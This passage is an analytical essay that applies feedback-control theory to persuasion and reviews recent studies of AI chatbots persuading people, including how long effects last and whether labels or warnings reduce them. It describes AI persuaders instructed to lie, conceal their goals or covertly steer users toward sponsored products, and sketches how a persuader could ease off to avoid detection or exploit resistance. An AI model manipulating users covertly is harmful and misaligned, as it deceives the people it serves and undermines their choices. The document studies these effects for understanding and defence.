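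Random misses cancel out over time, but if the persuader reads every reply as 10 points more favourable than it is, the loop settles 10 points short of the target, whatever the value of *k*.

### How steady are people's answers?

Fifteen points is a guess, but studies in which people answer the same question twice suggest it is about right. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, put 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, to 1,052 US adults and repeated them two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation between the first and second answers was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the answers ranked people in the same order both times.

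A correlation *r* can be turned into an estimate of the noise:

noise in one answer = spread of answers between people × √(1 − *r*)

If people's attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, a correlation of 0.76 implies noise of 14.7 points.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines a less steady kind of answer, people's descriptions of their willingness to take financial risks. People in a Berlin sample rated themselves from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, and the correlation between the two ratings was 0.54. A third of them moved by at least two points, and one in six by at least three. By the same formula, this implies noise of about 20 points on a 100-point scale. In an American survey with only four possible answers, 41% of people chose a different one two years later, but some of them must really have changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis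 fell between the two interviews.

Real change and careless answering are hard to tell apart when ratings are weeks or months apart, but easier when the gap is shorter. m-Path's *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM / EMA?* describes a study in which 91 people rated their emotions on a 0–100 slider ten times a day for a week. Each survey repeated one randomly chosen question within seconds. The two ratings differed by about 8 points, although nothing had happened in between. About 27% of the variation in each person's ratings over the week was noise of this kind. Attitudes may behave differently from emotions, but the result suggests that slider ratings are imprecise even when people answer honestly.

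Researchers can reduce the noise by asking several questions and averaging the answers, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with three items per issue in their 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders. If the errors in the three answers are independent, averaging cuts noise of 15 points to 8.7, and the long-run error at *gk* = 0.5 falls from 8.7 points to 5. A canvasser who asked a resident the same question three times in different words would get some of this benefit but would probably irritate the resident.

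In all these studies, though, people answered a direct question on a fixed scale. An ordinary persuader hears "I suppose so" or "we'll see" and has to infer the number. If that inference has an independent error of 20 points, it combines with the existing 15 to give a total noise of 25 points, and the long-run error at *gk* = 0.5 rises to 14.4 points. The 20 is illustrative, since none of these studies measured how well a persuader can infer a belief from a reply.

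Noise also makes it hard to learn which messages work. In the 2026 contest, the unrestricted AI moved opinions by about 13 points over a median of six turns, or roughly two points per turn. If each reading has 15 points of noise, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 21 points. A persuader with only such readings could not tell from one exchange whether the last message helped or hurt, and an adaptive controller would need dozens of exchanges to find out.

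A resident who answers "I hadn't thought about the rent" has named the argument that mattered, which a move from 40 to 42 on a rating scale would not reveal. Replies like this may therefore be worse than ratings for judging how far a person still has to move, but better for helping the persuader choose what to say next.

### Acting on old news

A reply can also be out of date. Suppose a resident needs a turn to think each argument over, so that every reply reflects the message before last. The canvasser still corrects after each reply, but the correction answers an error from one turn earlier:

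next error = present error − *gk* × previous error

The most responsive plant in the original example had *g* = 2 and *d* = −2. With *k* = 0.5 and a target of 10, it needed just one correction. With one turn of delay, the same rule does this:

| Turn | Output the controller acts on | Input | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | None yet | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 (turn 1) | 6 | 10 |
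| 4 | 18 (turn 2) | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 (turn 3) | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 (turn 4) | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 2 (turn 5) | 10 | 18 |

On turn 3 the output is exactly right, but the controller is still acting on the reading of 18 from turn 2, so it makes the same correction again and overshoots. By the time the turn 3 reading arrives, the output has fallen to 2. The cycle then repeats every six turns indefinitely.

Here *gk* is 1, which is the limit for a delay of one turn. The swings shrink if *gk* is below 1 and grow if it is above. Without delay the limit was 2, so one turn of delay halves it. For a delay of *m* turns the limit is 2 sin(π/(4*m* + 2)), which is about 0.62 for two turns.

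For plants with gains between 0.5 and 2, the best fixed setting without delay was *k* = 0.8. One turn of delay makes that setting unstable for the most responsive plants, so *k* has to stay below 0.5. With two turns, it has to stay below 0.31.

Delay and noise also worsen each other's effects. At *gk* = 0.5, with 15 points of noise, one turn of delay raises the long-run error from 8.7 points to 11.6.

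The canvasser can avoid the problem by spending a turn on small talk after each argument before judging its effect. Every correction then rests on an up-to-date reply, and the limit returns to 2. But this waiting takes up half the turns, which leaves two or three corrections in a six-turn conversation.

### Belief measured after every message

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show whether people respond with a lag. PersuasionTrace, the platform behind *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, also records a rating after every message from the persuader. The persuader was GPT-5, writing messages of at most 300 characters. It argued for a statement if the participant's first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Its instructions allowed it to lie, so any change in belief could have come from manipulation as well as fair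 argument.

The most detailed results come from 84 Americans who each spent four turns discussing the statement "Social media are making people stupid". Almost two thirds of them agreed with it fairly strongly at the start, so GPT-5 was mostly arguing that social media were not doing this. The researchers used a clustering method to sort the participants' ratings into two groups with similar patterns over time:

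- In a group of 44, belief hardly moved. The average change by the end was about 4 points out of 100 in the persuader's direction.
- In a group of 40, the average change was about 44 points. Most of it came early, and then people drifted partly back and settled.

The early movement in the second group is evidence against a long delay, at least for short messages on a familiar subject. The drift back is a different problem, because a persuader who judged success by the rating after the first or second message would have stopped too soon.

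The size of the difference between the groups matters more for the feedback account. If it reflects a difference in responsiveness, one group's gain is about 11 times the other's, compared with a factor of four in the turn-by-turn example. A fixed *k* that gives *gk* = 0.5 for the responsive group gives about 0.045 for the other. The persuader would then need about 50 corrections to cut the error to a tenth of its initial size with the unresponsive group. A persuader who uses one rule for both groups will be too slow for one or too forceful for the other, so it would help to find out early which group the listener belongs to.

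However, the clustering method produced two groups because the researchers set the number to two, and they say the overall amount of movement largely determined the split. People may vary continuously rather than fall into two types. Those who began with stronger agreement were more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because they had further to go. People who received more emotional messages were also more likely to be in that group, but GPT-5 may have written those messages in response to people who were already wavering.

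Frequent measurement may also change people's answers. The researchers warn that people who rate the same statement after every message may keep their answers steady to look consistent. Someone who never has to state a number might waver more.

The researchers used the same 84 people to test how closely an individual's outcome could be forecast. Before the conversation, each person had rated the statement and several related beliefs. The researchers gave these starting beliefs to three simulated listeners, ran new conversations, and compared the results with the real person's final belief. One simulated listener was the model with a hidden belief state, and the other two were language models. As a benchmark, the researchers also compared each person with other participants who had started with similar beliefs.

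| Source of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Simulator with a hidden belief state | 14.3 points |
| Language model told how the beliefs are connected | 14.5 |
| Plain language model | 14.5 |
| Another person with similar starting beliefs | 15.1 |

(Each figure averages the error in the final belief about social media with errors in the related beliefs and in how much those had changed.)

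Forecasts based on where someone started were therefore still off by about 14 points, and a carefully built model of the listener did hardly better than a stranger with similar views. The researchers treat the differences between simulators as a pilot result. Some of the 14-point error reflects noisy ratings rather than unpredictable people, since even a perfect forecast of someone's belief would miss their rating by several points. The comparison also left out simple baselines, such as assuming that everyone changes by the average amount.

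People's standing opinions are easier to predict. Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant, along with survey answers. The model matched 72.8% of participants' answers to other questions, while participants matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again. A persuader might therefore know quite well what a resident thinks today but have little idea how a conversation will change that, and feedback is most useful in this situation.

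### After the persuader leaves

When a heater stops, the room returns to the temperature set by the weather and the walls. In the follow-ups to the two large persuasion experiments, changes in opinion faded in a similar way. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about their views again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In one set of conversations 36% of the original effect remained, and in another 42%.

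The follow-up to the 2026 contest was longer. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months).

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | Range of uncertainty at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

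About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its original size as the human effect did. Hackenburg and colleagues had wondered whether it would fade faster, since the AI's long, quick messages leave listeners less time to think of objections.

The two follow-ups suggest that changes of opinion do not fade at the constant rate the Friedkin–Johnsen model implies. If 42% of the change were left after one month and the rate stayed the same, almost nothing would be left after ten months, far less than the 1.9 points found in the ten-month follow-up. One explanation is that most of the change fades within weeks and a small part is close to permanent. The comparison is rough, though, because the experiments used different models and issues. The true effect at ten months could also be as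 small as 0.4 points.

Effects on feelings can fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had American Democrats talk to a chatbot that answered as a typical Republican would. Afterwards, their warmth toward Republicans was 0.46 standard deviations higher than that of people who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. A week later the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers added participants from an earlier experiment, they found a small difference of 0.12 that chance was unlikely to explain.

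Some effects have not faded on this timescale. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which followed 400 people, a conversation with an AI raised a measure of intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, by 0.187 points, and the increase was the same 14 days later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks. Its index of movement in the chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 at the follow-up, but the index also rose after neutral conversations, from −0.020 to 0.030. Because the difference between the two only grew from 0.107 to 0.128, and fewer than 50 people took part in the follow-up, the results are better evidence that the effect lasts two weeks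 than that it grows.

### What continued contact would achieve

A persuader can counteract fading by coming back. Suppose each visit raises a resident's support by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated gain remains a month later. The gain is 10 points after the first visit and has fallen to 4 when the second begins. The second visit raises it to 14, and the third to 15.6. In the long run, with monthly visits, the gain swings between about 7 points just before a visit and 17 just after. A canvasser who wanted to keep the gain at 10 points or more would have to raise support by 15 points per visit or come more often.

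The persuader loses progress during long gaps between visits, but the gaps do not make the loop unstable. The limit on how infrequently a controller can measure applies to plants that diverge when left alone, while this resident returns to where they began.

The calculation assumes that the tenth visit works as well as the first and that its effect fades no more slowly. But a canvasser runs out of new arguments, so later visits may work less well, and a resident who has heard and repeated the same view for a year may come to hold it without help, so the effect may last longer. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. They also expect the practical importance of AI persuasion to depend on how often people talk to AI, and hundreds of millions already use chatbots every week. Few campaigns could afford to send a canvasser to the same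 door every few days, but a chatbot company already has daily contact with anyone who uses its product every day.

### Lasting beliefs and single acts

Fading matters less to a persuader who needs the listener to act only once. A canvasser who calls the day before the vote on the tram line needs the resident's support to last only a day. If the vote is a month away, more than half of the effect may be gone by then, so the canvasser would do better to call later.

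The donation experiment in the 2026 contest shows the difference. The AI raised immediate donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another pound and the same choice, and could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the professional canvassers. The persuasion had worn off, and giving more the first time had not made people more generous donors, but the charity still had the money from the first round.

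Lira Luttges and colleagues also tested an immediate choice. After a five-minute chat, participants chose between a three-minute conversation with a real supporter of the other party and three minutes of thinking about their own death. Among those who had talked to a chatbot representing the other side, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had debated cats and dogs. Participants then did what they had chosen, so the chatbot's influence had to last only until they made the choice.

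A swindler needs the victim to believe the story only until the bank transfer goes through. Someone who wants to keep a follower in a movement, or a customer paying a monthly fee, must either create a belief that lasts between contacts or keep making contact. Rules that let buyers cancel a doorstep sale within a set number of days move some purchases from the first case to the second, because the salesperson's influence then has to outlast the cancellation period.

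### Few turns and a limited push

Most conversations leave little time for correction. In the 2026 contest, persuasive conversations on political issues had a median of six turns and lasted 14 minutes, and those about donations had five turns and lasted ten. That is enough for a listener who responds well, but the least responsive plant in the original example needed about eight corrections to cut its error to a tenth. All these participants had agreed to take part in a paid study. In both studies, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up such long and demanding conversations outside that setting.

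More turns would not help if the messages had already reached their limit. A heater at full power cannot respond to a larger error by heating more, and engineers call such an actuator saturated. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tested would have an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The average set-up in the experiment achieved 9.4 and 15.2 points respectively. The researchers also mention communication theories in which there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

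On those figures, a persuader who starts 40 points from the target will usually fall well short, however good the corrections are. In theory, five corrections at *gk* = 0.5 would reduce the error to about one point, apart from noise, but only if the input could be as large as the rule requires. People vary widely around these averages, however. The 40 people in the more responsive PersuasionTrace group moved by about 44 points in four turns, while most of the others hardly moved.

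The persuader may not need 40 points either. A resident whose support score moves from 40 to 55 is still lukewarm about the tram line, but may now vote for it. In the 2026 contest, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the various groups of human persuaders. When the set point is a choice between two options, the loop only has to move the listener just past the middle of the scale, and noise or a small remaining error matters only for people who end up close to the middle.

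## What changes when the person knows they are being steered?

A resident who realises that the canvasser is fitting each argument to the last reply may start to behave differently, whereas a furnace runs the same way with or without a thermostat. The resident may move away from the canvasser's view, which changes the sign of the gain, or push back to protect their own, which adds a second controller acting on the same plant. They may also say things they do not mean, which gives the plant control of the sensor, or shut the door, which breaks the loop.

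### When correcting makes the error grow

The turn-by-turn rule depends on a larger input raising the output. Suppose instead that the resident moves the other way under pressure, so that *g* = −0.5. With *d* = −2 and the usual opening plan of 10, the output is −7, 17 short of the target. With *k* = 0.5, each correction multiplies the error by 1 + 0.25, or 1.25. The error grows to 21 after one correction, 42 after four and 101 after eight. A smaller *k* slows the growth but does not stop it.

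Psychological reactance is the urge to resist that people feel when pressure seems to threaten their freedom to choose. Reactance can make the gain negative, but it can also just reduce the gain, which harms the controller much less. If the gain falls from 1 to 0.5, the same rule needs about eight corrections instead of four to cut the error to a tenth.

People do not seem to usually respond to persuasion by moving in the opposite direction. In the 2026 contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly half of those who initially opposed the AI's position ended up agreeing with it. A minority may still have moved away from it, and a persuader needs some way to detect when someone responds like this.

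### Searching for the right direction

In 1983 the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every plant of a certain simple kind without knowing the sign of the gain. Roger Nussbaum, a mathematician, proved him wrong the same year. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, explain the solution for a plant whose output *y* changes at the rate *ay* + *bu*. The controller has to bring *y* to zero without knowing *a* or *b*, and *b* may be positive or negative. It uses

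*u* = *N*(*k*)*y*, with *N*(*k*) = *k*² cos *k*

where *k* is no longer a fixed setting but rises at the rate *y*². It therefore keeps rising for as long as there is any error. As it rises, the cosine makes the controller push first one way and then the other, and *k*² makes each swing stronger than the last. Eventually a swing in the right direction is strong enough to bring *y* to zero. Then *k* stops rising, and the direction no longer changes.

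The proof is by contradiction. At any moment, *y*² equals its starting value, plus 2*a* times the rise in *k*, plus 2*b* times the area under *N* over that rise. If *k* grew without limit, the swings in *N* would at some point make the last term negative enough to outweigh the other two, whatever the sign of *b*. But *y*² cannot be negative, so *k* must stay bounded.

Searching this way can produce large errors even on the easiest plants. Let *a* = 0, and start with *y* = 1 and *k* = 0. If *b* = 1, the controller begins by pushing the wrong way, and the error reaches 1.4 before the direction changes, then disappears. If *b* = −1, the controller begins by pushing the right way, and the error falls to about 0.26. But *k* is still rising, so the direction flips too early, and the error climbs to 6.4 before the next flip brings it down.

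The swings can be far larger if the plant is unstable without control. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a related controller on such a plant, and an output that started at 1 peaked at 300,000. They also showed that a small, persistent ripple in the measurements can make a controller of Nussbaum's type unstable, because the ripple keeps adding to *k* and the controller never settles on a direction.

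A canvasser who searched like this would argue for the tram line, then more strongly against it, then even more strongly for it, watching each time for a change in the resident's support. The usual noise in replies would make the result of each trial hard to interpret. Unlike Nussbaum's plant, the resident would also remember the earlier speeches, and would have little reason to trust someone who had argued both sides.

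In Closed Loop's *A (Control) Engineer among the Psychologists* (1991), an edited email discussion, Wayne Hershberger describes a gentler method that *E. coli* uses to steer. The bacterium tumbles into a random new direction less often when its current course is working. The building controller that tried small random changes searched in much the same way. This method would keep a canvasser's mistakes small, but it is slow and works only if the resident replies honestly.

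### A person with their own set point

A reversed gain is still a property of a passive plant. Perceptual control theory, which William Powers and his colleagues began to publish in 1960, describes people as controllers. Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, explain that people have set points for what they perceive and act to keep their perceptions there. If *r* is a person's set point, *D* is how far an outside influence would move the perception if the person did nothing, and *G* is the strength of the person's own feedback, the perception settles at

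*p* = *rG*/(1 + *G*) + *D*/(1 + *G*)

With *G* = 20, a push that would have moved the perception by 21 points moves it by only one, because the person's actions cancel the other 20. The person is defending a set point, but someone who looked only at those actions would see a response to the push.

Suppose a canvasser wants a resident's support at 70 and the resident wants to keep it at 40. Both use integral action. After each turn, each of them adds a quarter of the distance between the present level and their own set point to their push. Support starts at 40 and settles at 55, but neither side can relax there:

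| After | Canvasser's total push | Resident's total push back | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 45 points | 30 points | 55 |
| 20 turns | 82.5 | 67.5 | 55 |

Each side has to push 3.75 points harder every turn to keep support level. If the canvasser runs out of arguments first, the resident keeps pushing until support is back at 40. The stubborn people in the Friedkin–Johnsen model are easier to move, because their anchor does not pull harder the longer someone resists it.

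The best-known demonstration of the theory uses two rubber bands knotted together. A demonstrator and a volunteer each hold a pen in one of the loops, over a whiteboard, and the volunteer has secret instructions to keep the knot over a dot. Whenever the demonstrator moves their pen, the volunteer has to move theirs by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction, and so draws a figure they never intended.

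Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of this and asked what the volunteer's instructions had been. None of the 102 people in the first study answered correctly, and a common guess was that the volunteer had to draw something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In an online study, 13% of the 203 people who were new to the demonstration got it right. Telling people to watch the knot hardly helped. Five out of 40 succeeded, compared with four out of 39 who watched the pen.

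A persuader can make the same mistake. A resident who argues about rents may care about rents, or may be defending something else, such as their standing with the neighbours or their right to make up their own mind. If they are defending something else, they will raise a new objection however well the persuader answers the one about rents.

The demonstration also shows how to use a person's resistance to steer them. Because the volunteer mirrors every push, the demonstrator can make the volunteer's pen draw almost any shape. Resistance protects only what a person is watching, so the volunteer controls the knot but not the pen. Similarly, a swindler who says that a thief has got into the victim's bank account threatens the victim's sense of security. The victim moves the money to a "safe" account to feel secure again, so the swindler doesn't have to overcome any resistance.

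The evidence for the theory comes mainly from studies of movement. Powers and colleagues report that when someone used a mouse to follow a moving target for a minute, a model with one feedback loop and a delay of roughly an eighth of a second matched the mouse's position with an error of 3.6% of the target's range. The person's own tracking error was 10%, so the model must have reproduced some of the person's mistakes. *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity* fitted such models to 20 adults and found that a model built from a person's own data matched their later tracking better than models built from other people's data. A proponent's review, *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery*, notes that researchers have extracted such individual profiles only for simple motor control. The claim that people defend a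 political opinion as they defend the position of a knot is much more speculative.

Control engineers have also questioned how much behaviour the theory covers. In Closed Loop's *Two Views of Control-System Models* (1993), the engineer Hans Blom objects that a high jumper tries to get as high as possible instead of holding anything at a set level, and that a child who has touched a hot stove once relies on memory to avoid it afterwards. He adds that people pursue many goals at once, so outside the simplest experiments it is hard to say they are controlling any one variable. Powers replies that the jumper controls sensed acceleration up to the moment of take-off. Another engineer, Izhak Bar-Kana, argued in the earlier discussion that an experienced driver on a familiar road steers mostly by prediction and uses feedback for small corrections.

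Blom's most useful example for persuasion is a room with a heater and an air conditioner. The two work against each other if the heater is set to 22 °C and the air conditioner to 20 °C, but with the settings swapped, neither runs between 20 and 22 °C. People may likewise have limits instead of exact set points. A resident who would resist being turned into a tram campaigner may not mind moving from 40 to 50, and a persuader who stays within those limits meets no opposition. The persuader could also appeal to a goal the resident already has, such as getting to work on time, so that the resident changes their own view of the tram line.

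### False replies and closed doors

An aware person can also interfere with the measurement. Suppose the resident's support is really 3 and the canvasser wants it at 10. If the resident says what the canvasser hopes to hear, the reading is 10, the error is zero, and the controller stops. Integral action does not help, because it adds up only measured errors.

Occasional politeness is a sensor error that a persuader might learn to allow for. Feigned agreement is harder to correct for because it depends on what the persuader does. If canvassers leave as soon as they hear agreement, residents who want to be left alone will agree. If canvassers learn to distrust quick agreement and keep talking, those residents will agree more slowly or invent a reason. Sincere and feigned agreement then sound the same. If everyone gives the same reply whatever they believe, the persuader can do no better than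 give a fixed speech.

When the person knows they are being steered, the problem becomes a game, in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. An engineer can normally describe the possible plants before designing a rule for them, but here the choice of rule changes how the person behaves. The person can also hide or fake their response, whereas even the adversary in Liu's theorem, which chose the plant's responses to defeat the controller, had to let the controller see the true output. The persuader can ask for something people are reluctant to give insincerely, such as a signature or a small payment, but the person can then refuse.

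An autonomous car can nudge into the next lane so that the driver behind slows down and makes room. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues found that established methods for robots to influence people worked in the first few encounters, but that people then adapted to avoid or ignore the robot. After several merges, for example, a driver may speed up to block the car. The methods failed because they relied on people always responding to the same action in the same way.

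Sagheb and colleagues' alternative treats the person's strategy as a hidden state that the robot's actions can change. The robot estimates both the current strategy and how it is likely to shift, so it can give up an immediate gain that would make the driver more aggressive later. They tested this with 11 people interacting with a drone and 20 driving a simulated car. Over more than 25 repeated encounters, the robot maintained its influence better than it did with earlier methods. The improvement came from giving the robot a richer model of the person, which counts against the idea that feedback alone is enough once people adapt. But the model did not have to be complete from the start, because the robot learned about each person during the interaction.

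The drivers could change strategy, but they could not misreport where their cars were. They also had to share the road with the robot, whereas a resident can end the conversation. Leaving ends the feedback permanently, so every extra turn risks losing the listener. If a persuader's approach makes 15% of listeners leave after each turn, only 27% will remain after eight turns, which is about how long the least responsive plant in the original example needed. Those who remain are probably the ones who mind the approach least, so a persuader who learns only from completed conversations will underestimate how much resistance it creates.

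### Did "mmm-hmm" work on people who had not noticed?

Psychologists once thought they could steer what people said without the people noticing. In 1955 Joel Greenspoon published an experiment in which people said whatever single words came to mind. When he murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun, they produced more plurals. He left out the few people who had worked out the connection, so the result seemed to show that approval changes behaviour automatically. Other researchers found similar effects, and the method became known as verbal conditioning. It is a simple feedback loop in which the experimenter reacts to each word and doesn't need to predict the next one.

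In the early 1960s Don Dulany argued that Greenspoon's questions had missed a different kind of awareness. Someone who says "diamonds" and hears a murmur of approval may decide that the experimenter wants more jewels, and go on to "rubies" and "pearls". This guess is wrong but still produces plurals, and a person who held it would not have mentioned plurals when Greenspoon asked.

Charles Spielberger and his colleagues questioned people more thoroughly. They found that people who could state the connection between their words and the experimenter's approval gave more of the approved words, while the others hardly changed. When people wrote down their thoughts during the task, the increase began at about the time they noticed the connection. Among those who noticed, the change was greatest in people who wanted the experimenter's approval. Defenders of automatic conditioning replied that detailed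 questions might suggest the rule to people, or that people might infer it afterwards from what they had been saying.

If Dulany and Spielberger were right, these experiments are poor evidence for covert steering, because the participants were also controllers, trying to find out what the experimenter wanted and supply it. Awareness would have increased the gain because the participants were willing. It should reduce the gain when people are unwilling, and experiments on warnings test this more directly.

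### Labels, warnings and disclosed intent

Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined many experiments on warnings about persuasion in *Forewarned and forearmed?* (2003). They found that warned people were harder to persuade once they had heard the message. Before hearing it, though, some people shifted toward the position they expected the message to take, perhaps to avoid looking gullible later.

Newer studies test whether it helps to know that the persuader is an AI. The main evidence that it does not comes from *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI wrote it, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.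 Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no detectable difference to how much people's views changed.

People sometimes rate an argument lower when they think an AI wrote it, as several experiments in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* found, but an argument they rate low may still change their minds. Labels can matter more for images. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people who saw a label on an AI-generated image were less inclined to believe what the image implied. An argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, but an image serves as evidence that something happened, and a label undermines that evidence.

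Gallegos and colleagues used fixed messages, so their study does not involve feedback. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a live chatbot with 1,500 British adults across 60 policy issues. One group got no notice. Before and during the chat, a second group saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its goal.

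*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general warning, which told people that AI models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the AI usually argued against the participant's starting position.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a choice instead of an opinion. They had 2,012 people pick an e-book to keep, and secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some participants talked to an AI model instructed to steer them toward those books. In one version, the researchers warned people beforehand that the model would promote certain books, and marked those books as sponsored.

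| Study | What people learned | Result without the notice | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | Average shift of 9.7 points across all groups | No detectable difference (0.1 points) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chat partner is an AI | Shift of 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Also its goal and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
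| Orchinik and Rand | AI may try to persuade or manipulate | Shift of 8.4 points | About half as much |
| Salvi and colleagues | The AI promotes certain books | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |

The chatbot label may have failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% knew this even without the label. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. It does not require providers to disclose the chatbot's goal, which was the information that made a difference.

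The size of a general warning's benefit is uncertain, because the estimate of "about half" depends on how the reductions are combined. Orchinik and Rand got 48% by calculating the percentage reduction for each issue or strategy and then combining the percentages. When they combined the reductions in points instead, they got 2.1 points, a quarter of the average shift of 8.4. Both calculations show a clear effect, and the warning did not measurably reduce people's trust in AI in general.

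In both studies of political persuasion, knowing the persuader's intent lowered the gain, but people still moved toward its position on average. People who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were hardly any angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had not seen the instructions, so the chatbot had at least as many chances to adjust its approach, yet it moved them only half as far.

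Awareness did not clearly make people leave either. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, the dropout rate was 7.9% without a warning, 10.3% with the general warning, and 11.6% with a warning that also said which side the AI would take. These differences may be due to chance. However, all these participants were in a study, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made everyone complete at least two rounds. Someone who received the same notice from a real campaign could ignore the chatbot.

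The book experiment is the clearest exception. People would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time by chance, so the notice removed only about a seventh of the AI's effect, and the difference was not statistically significant. People may have had little reason to resist, since a sponsored book could suit them as well as any other. They also could not easily argue with the AI about books they had not read. Afterwards, the researchers offered participants a dollar in exchange for their book, then repeated the offer once they had revealed which books were sponsored. The second time, the share who kept their book was about five percentage points lower in every group the AI had tried to persuade, including the one that had known about the promotion from the start.

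### Knowing the tactic, and a persuader who eases off

A person can know who is speaking without noticing what they are doing. A resident who knows that the canvasser works for the tram company may still not notice that each argument leaves out the cost. In the book experiment, only 22% of people whom the AI steered without a notice reported any bias, but 80% of the products those people named were sponsored. The difficulty was noticing the steering, since people who noticed it could usually tell which products it was promoting.

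Learning which side the persuader is on may add little to a general warning. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, naming the side that the AI would take worked no better than warning that it might be selective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the chatbot's goal, method and concealment all at once, so it is unclear which of these made people more resistant.

Inoculation theory, which William McGuire developed in 1961, holds that people can prepare a defence against an argument or trick by first practising on a weakened version of it. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains (2010) confirmed that this works and found that the protection extends to arguments the training did not cover. This wider protection matters because a persuader who adjusts to each reply will soon move on from any argument the listener has prepared for.

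A persuader can adjust to suspicion too. A controller could treat signs of irritation as a second output and reduce the pressure when they appear, staying within the range that the person does not defend. Avoiding notice this way weakens the persuader's influence but does not eliminate it. When Salvi and colleagues told the AI to hide its intentions and persuade subtly, people's ability to identify the promoted books fell by about half. The share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%, which is still about twice what chance would produce.

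No experiment here tested a chatbot designed to detect and respond to suspicion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen. It had access to their objections, but this did not restore its influence. It was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so it may have answered the objections without detecting the distrust behind them. Sagheb and colleagues' robots, which accounted for how people were adapting, kept more of their influence. A persuader whose listener knows they are being steered may likewise need to model what the listener thinks the persuader is doing, as well as what they think about the topic.
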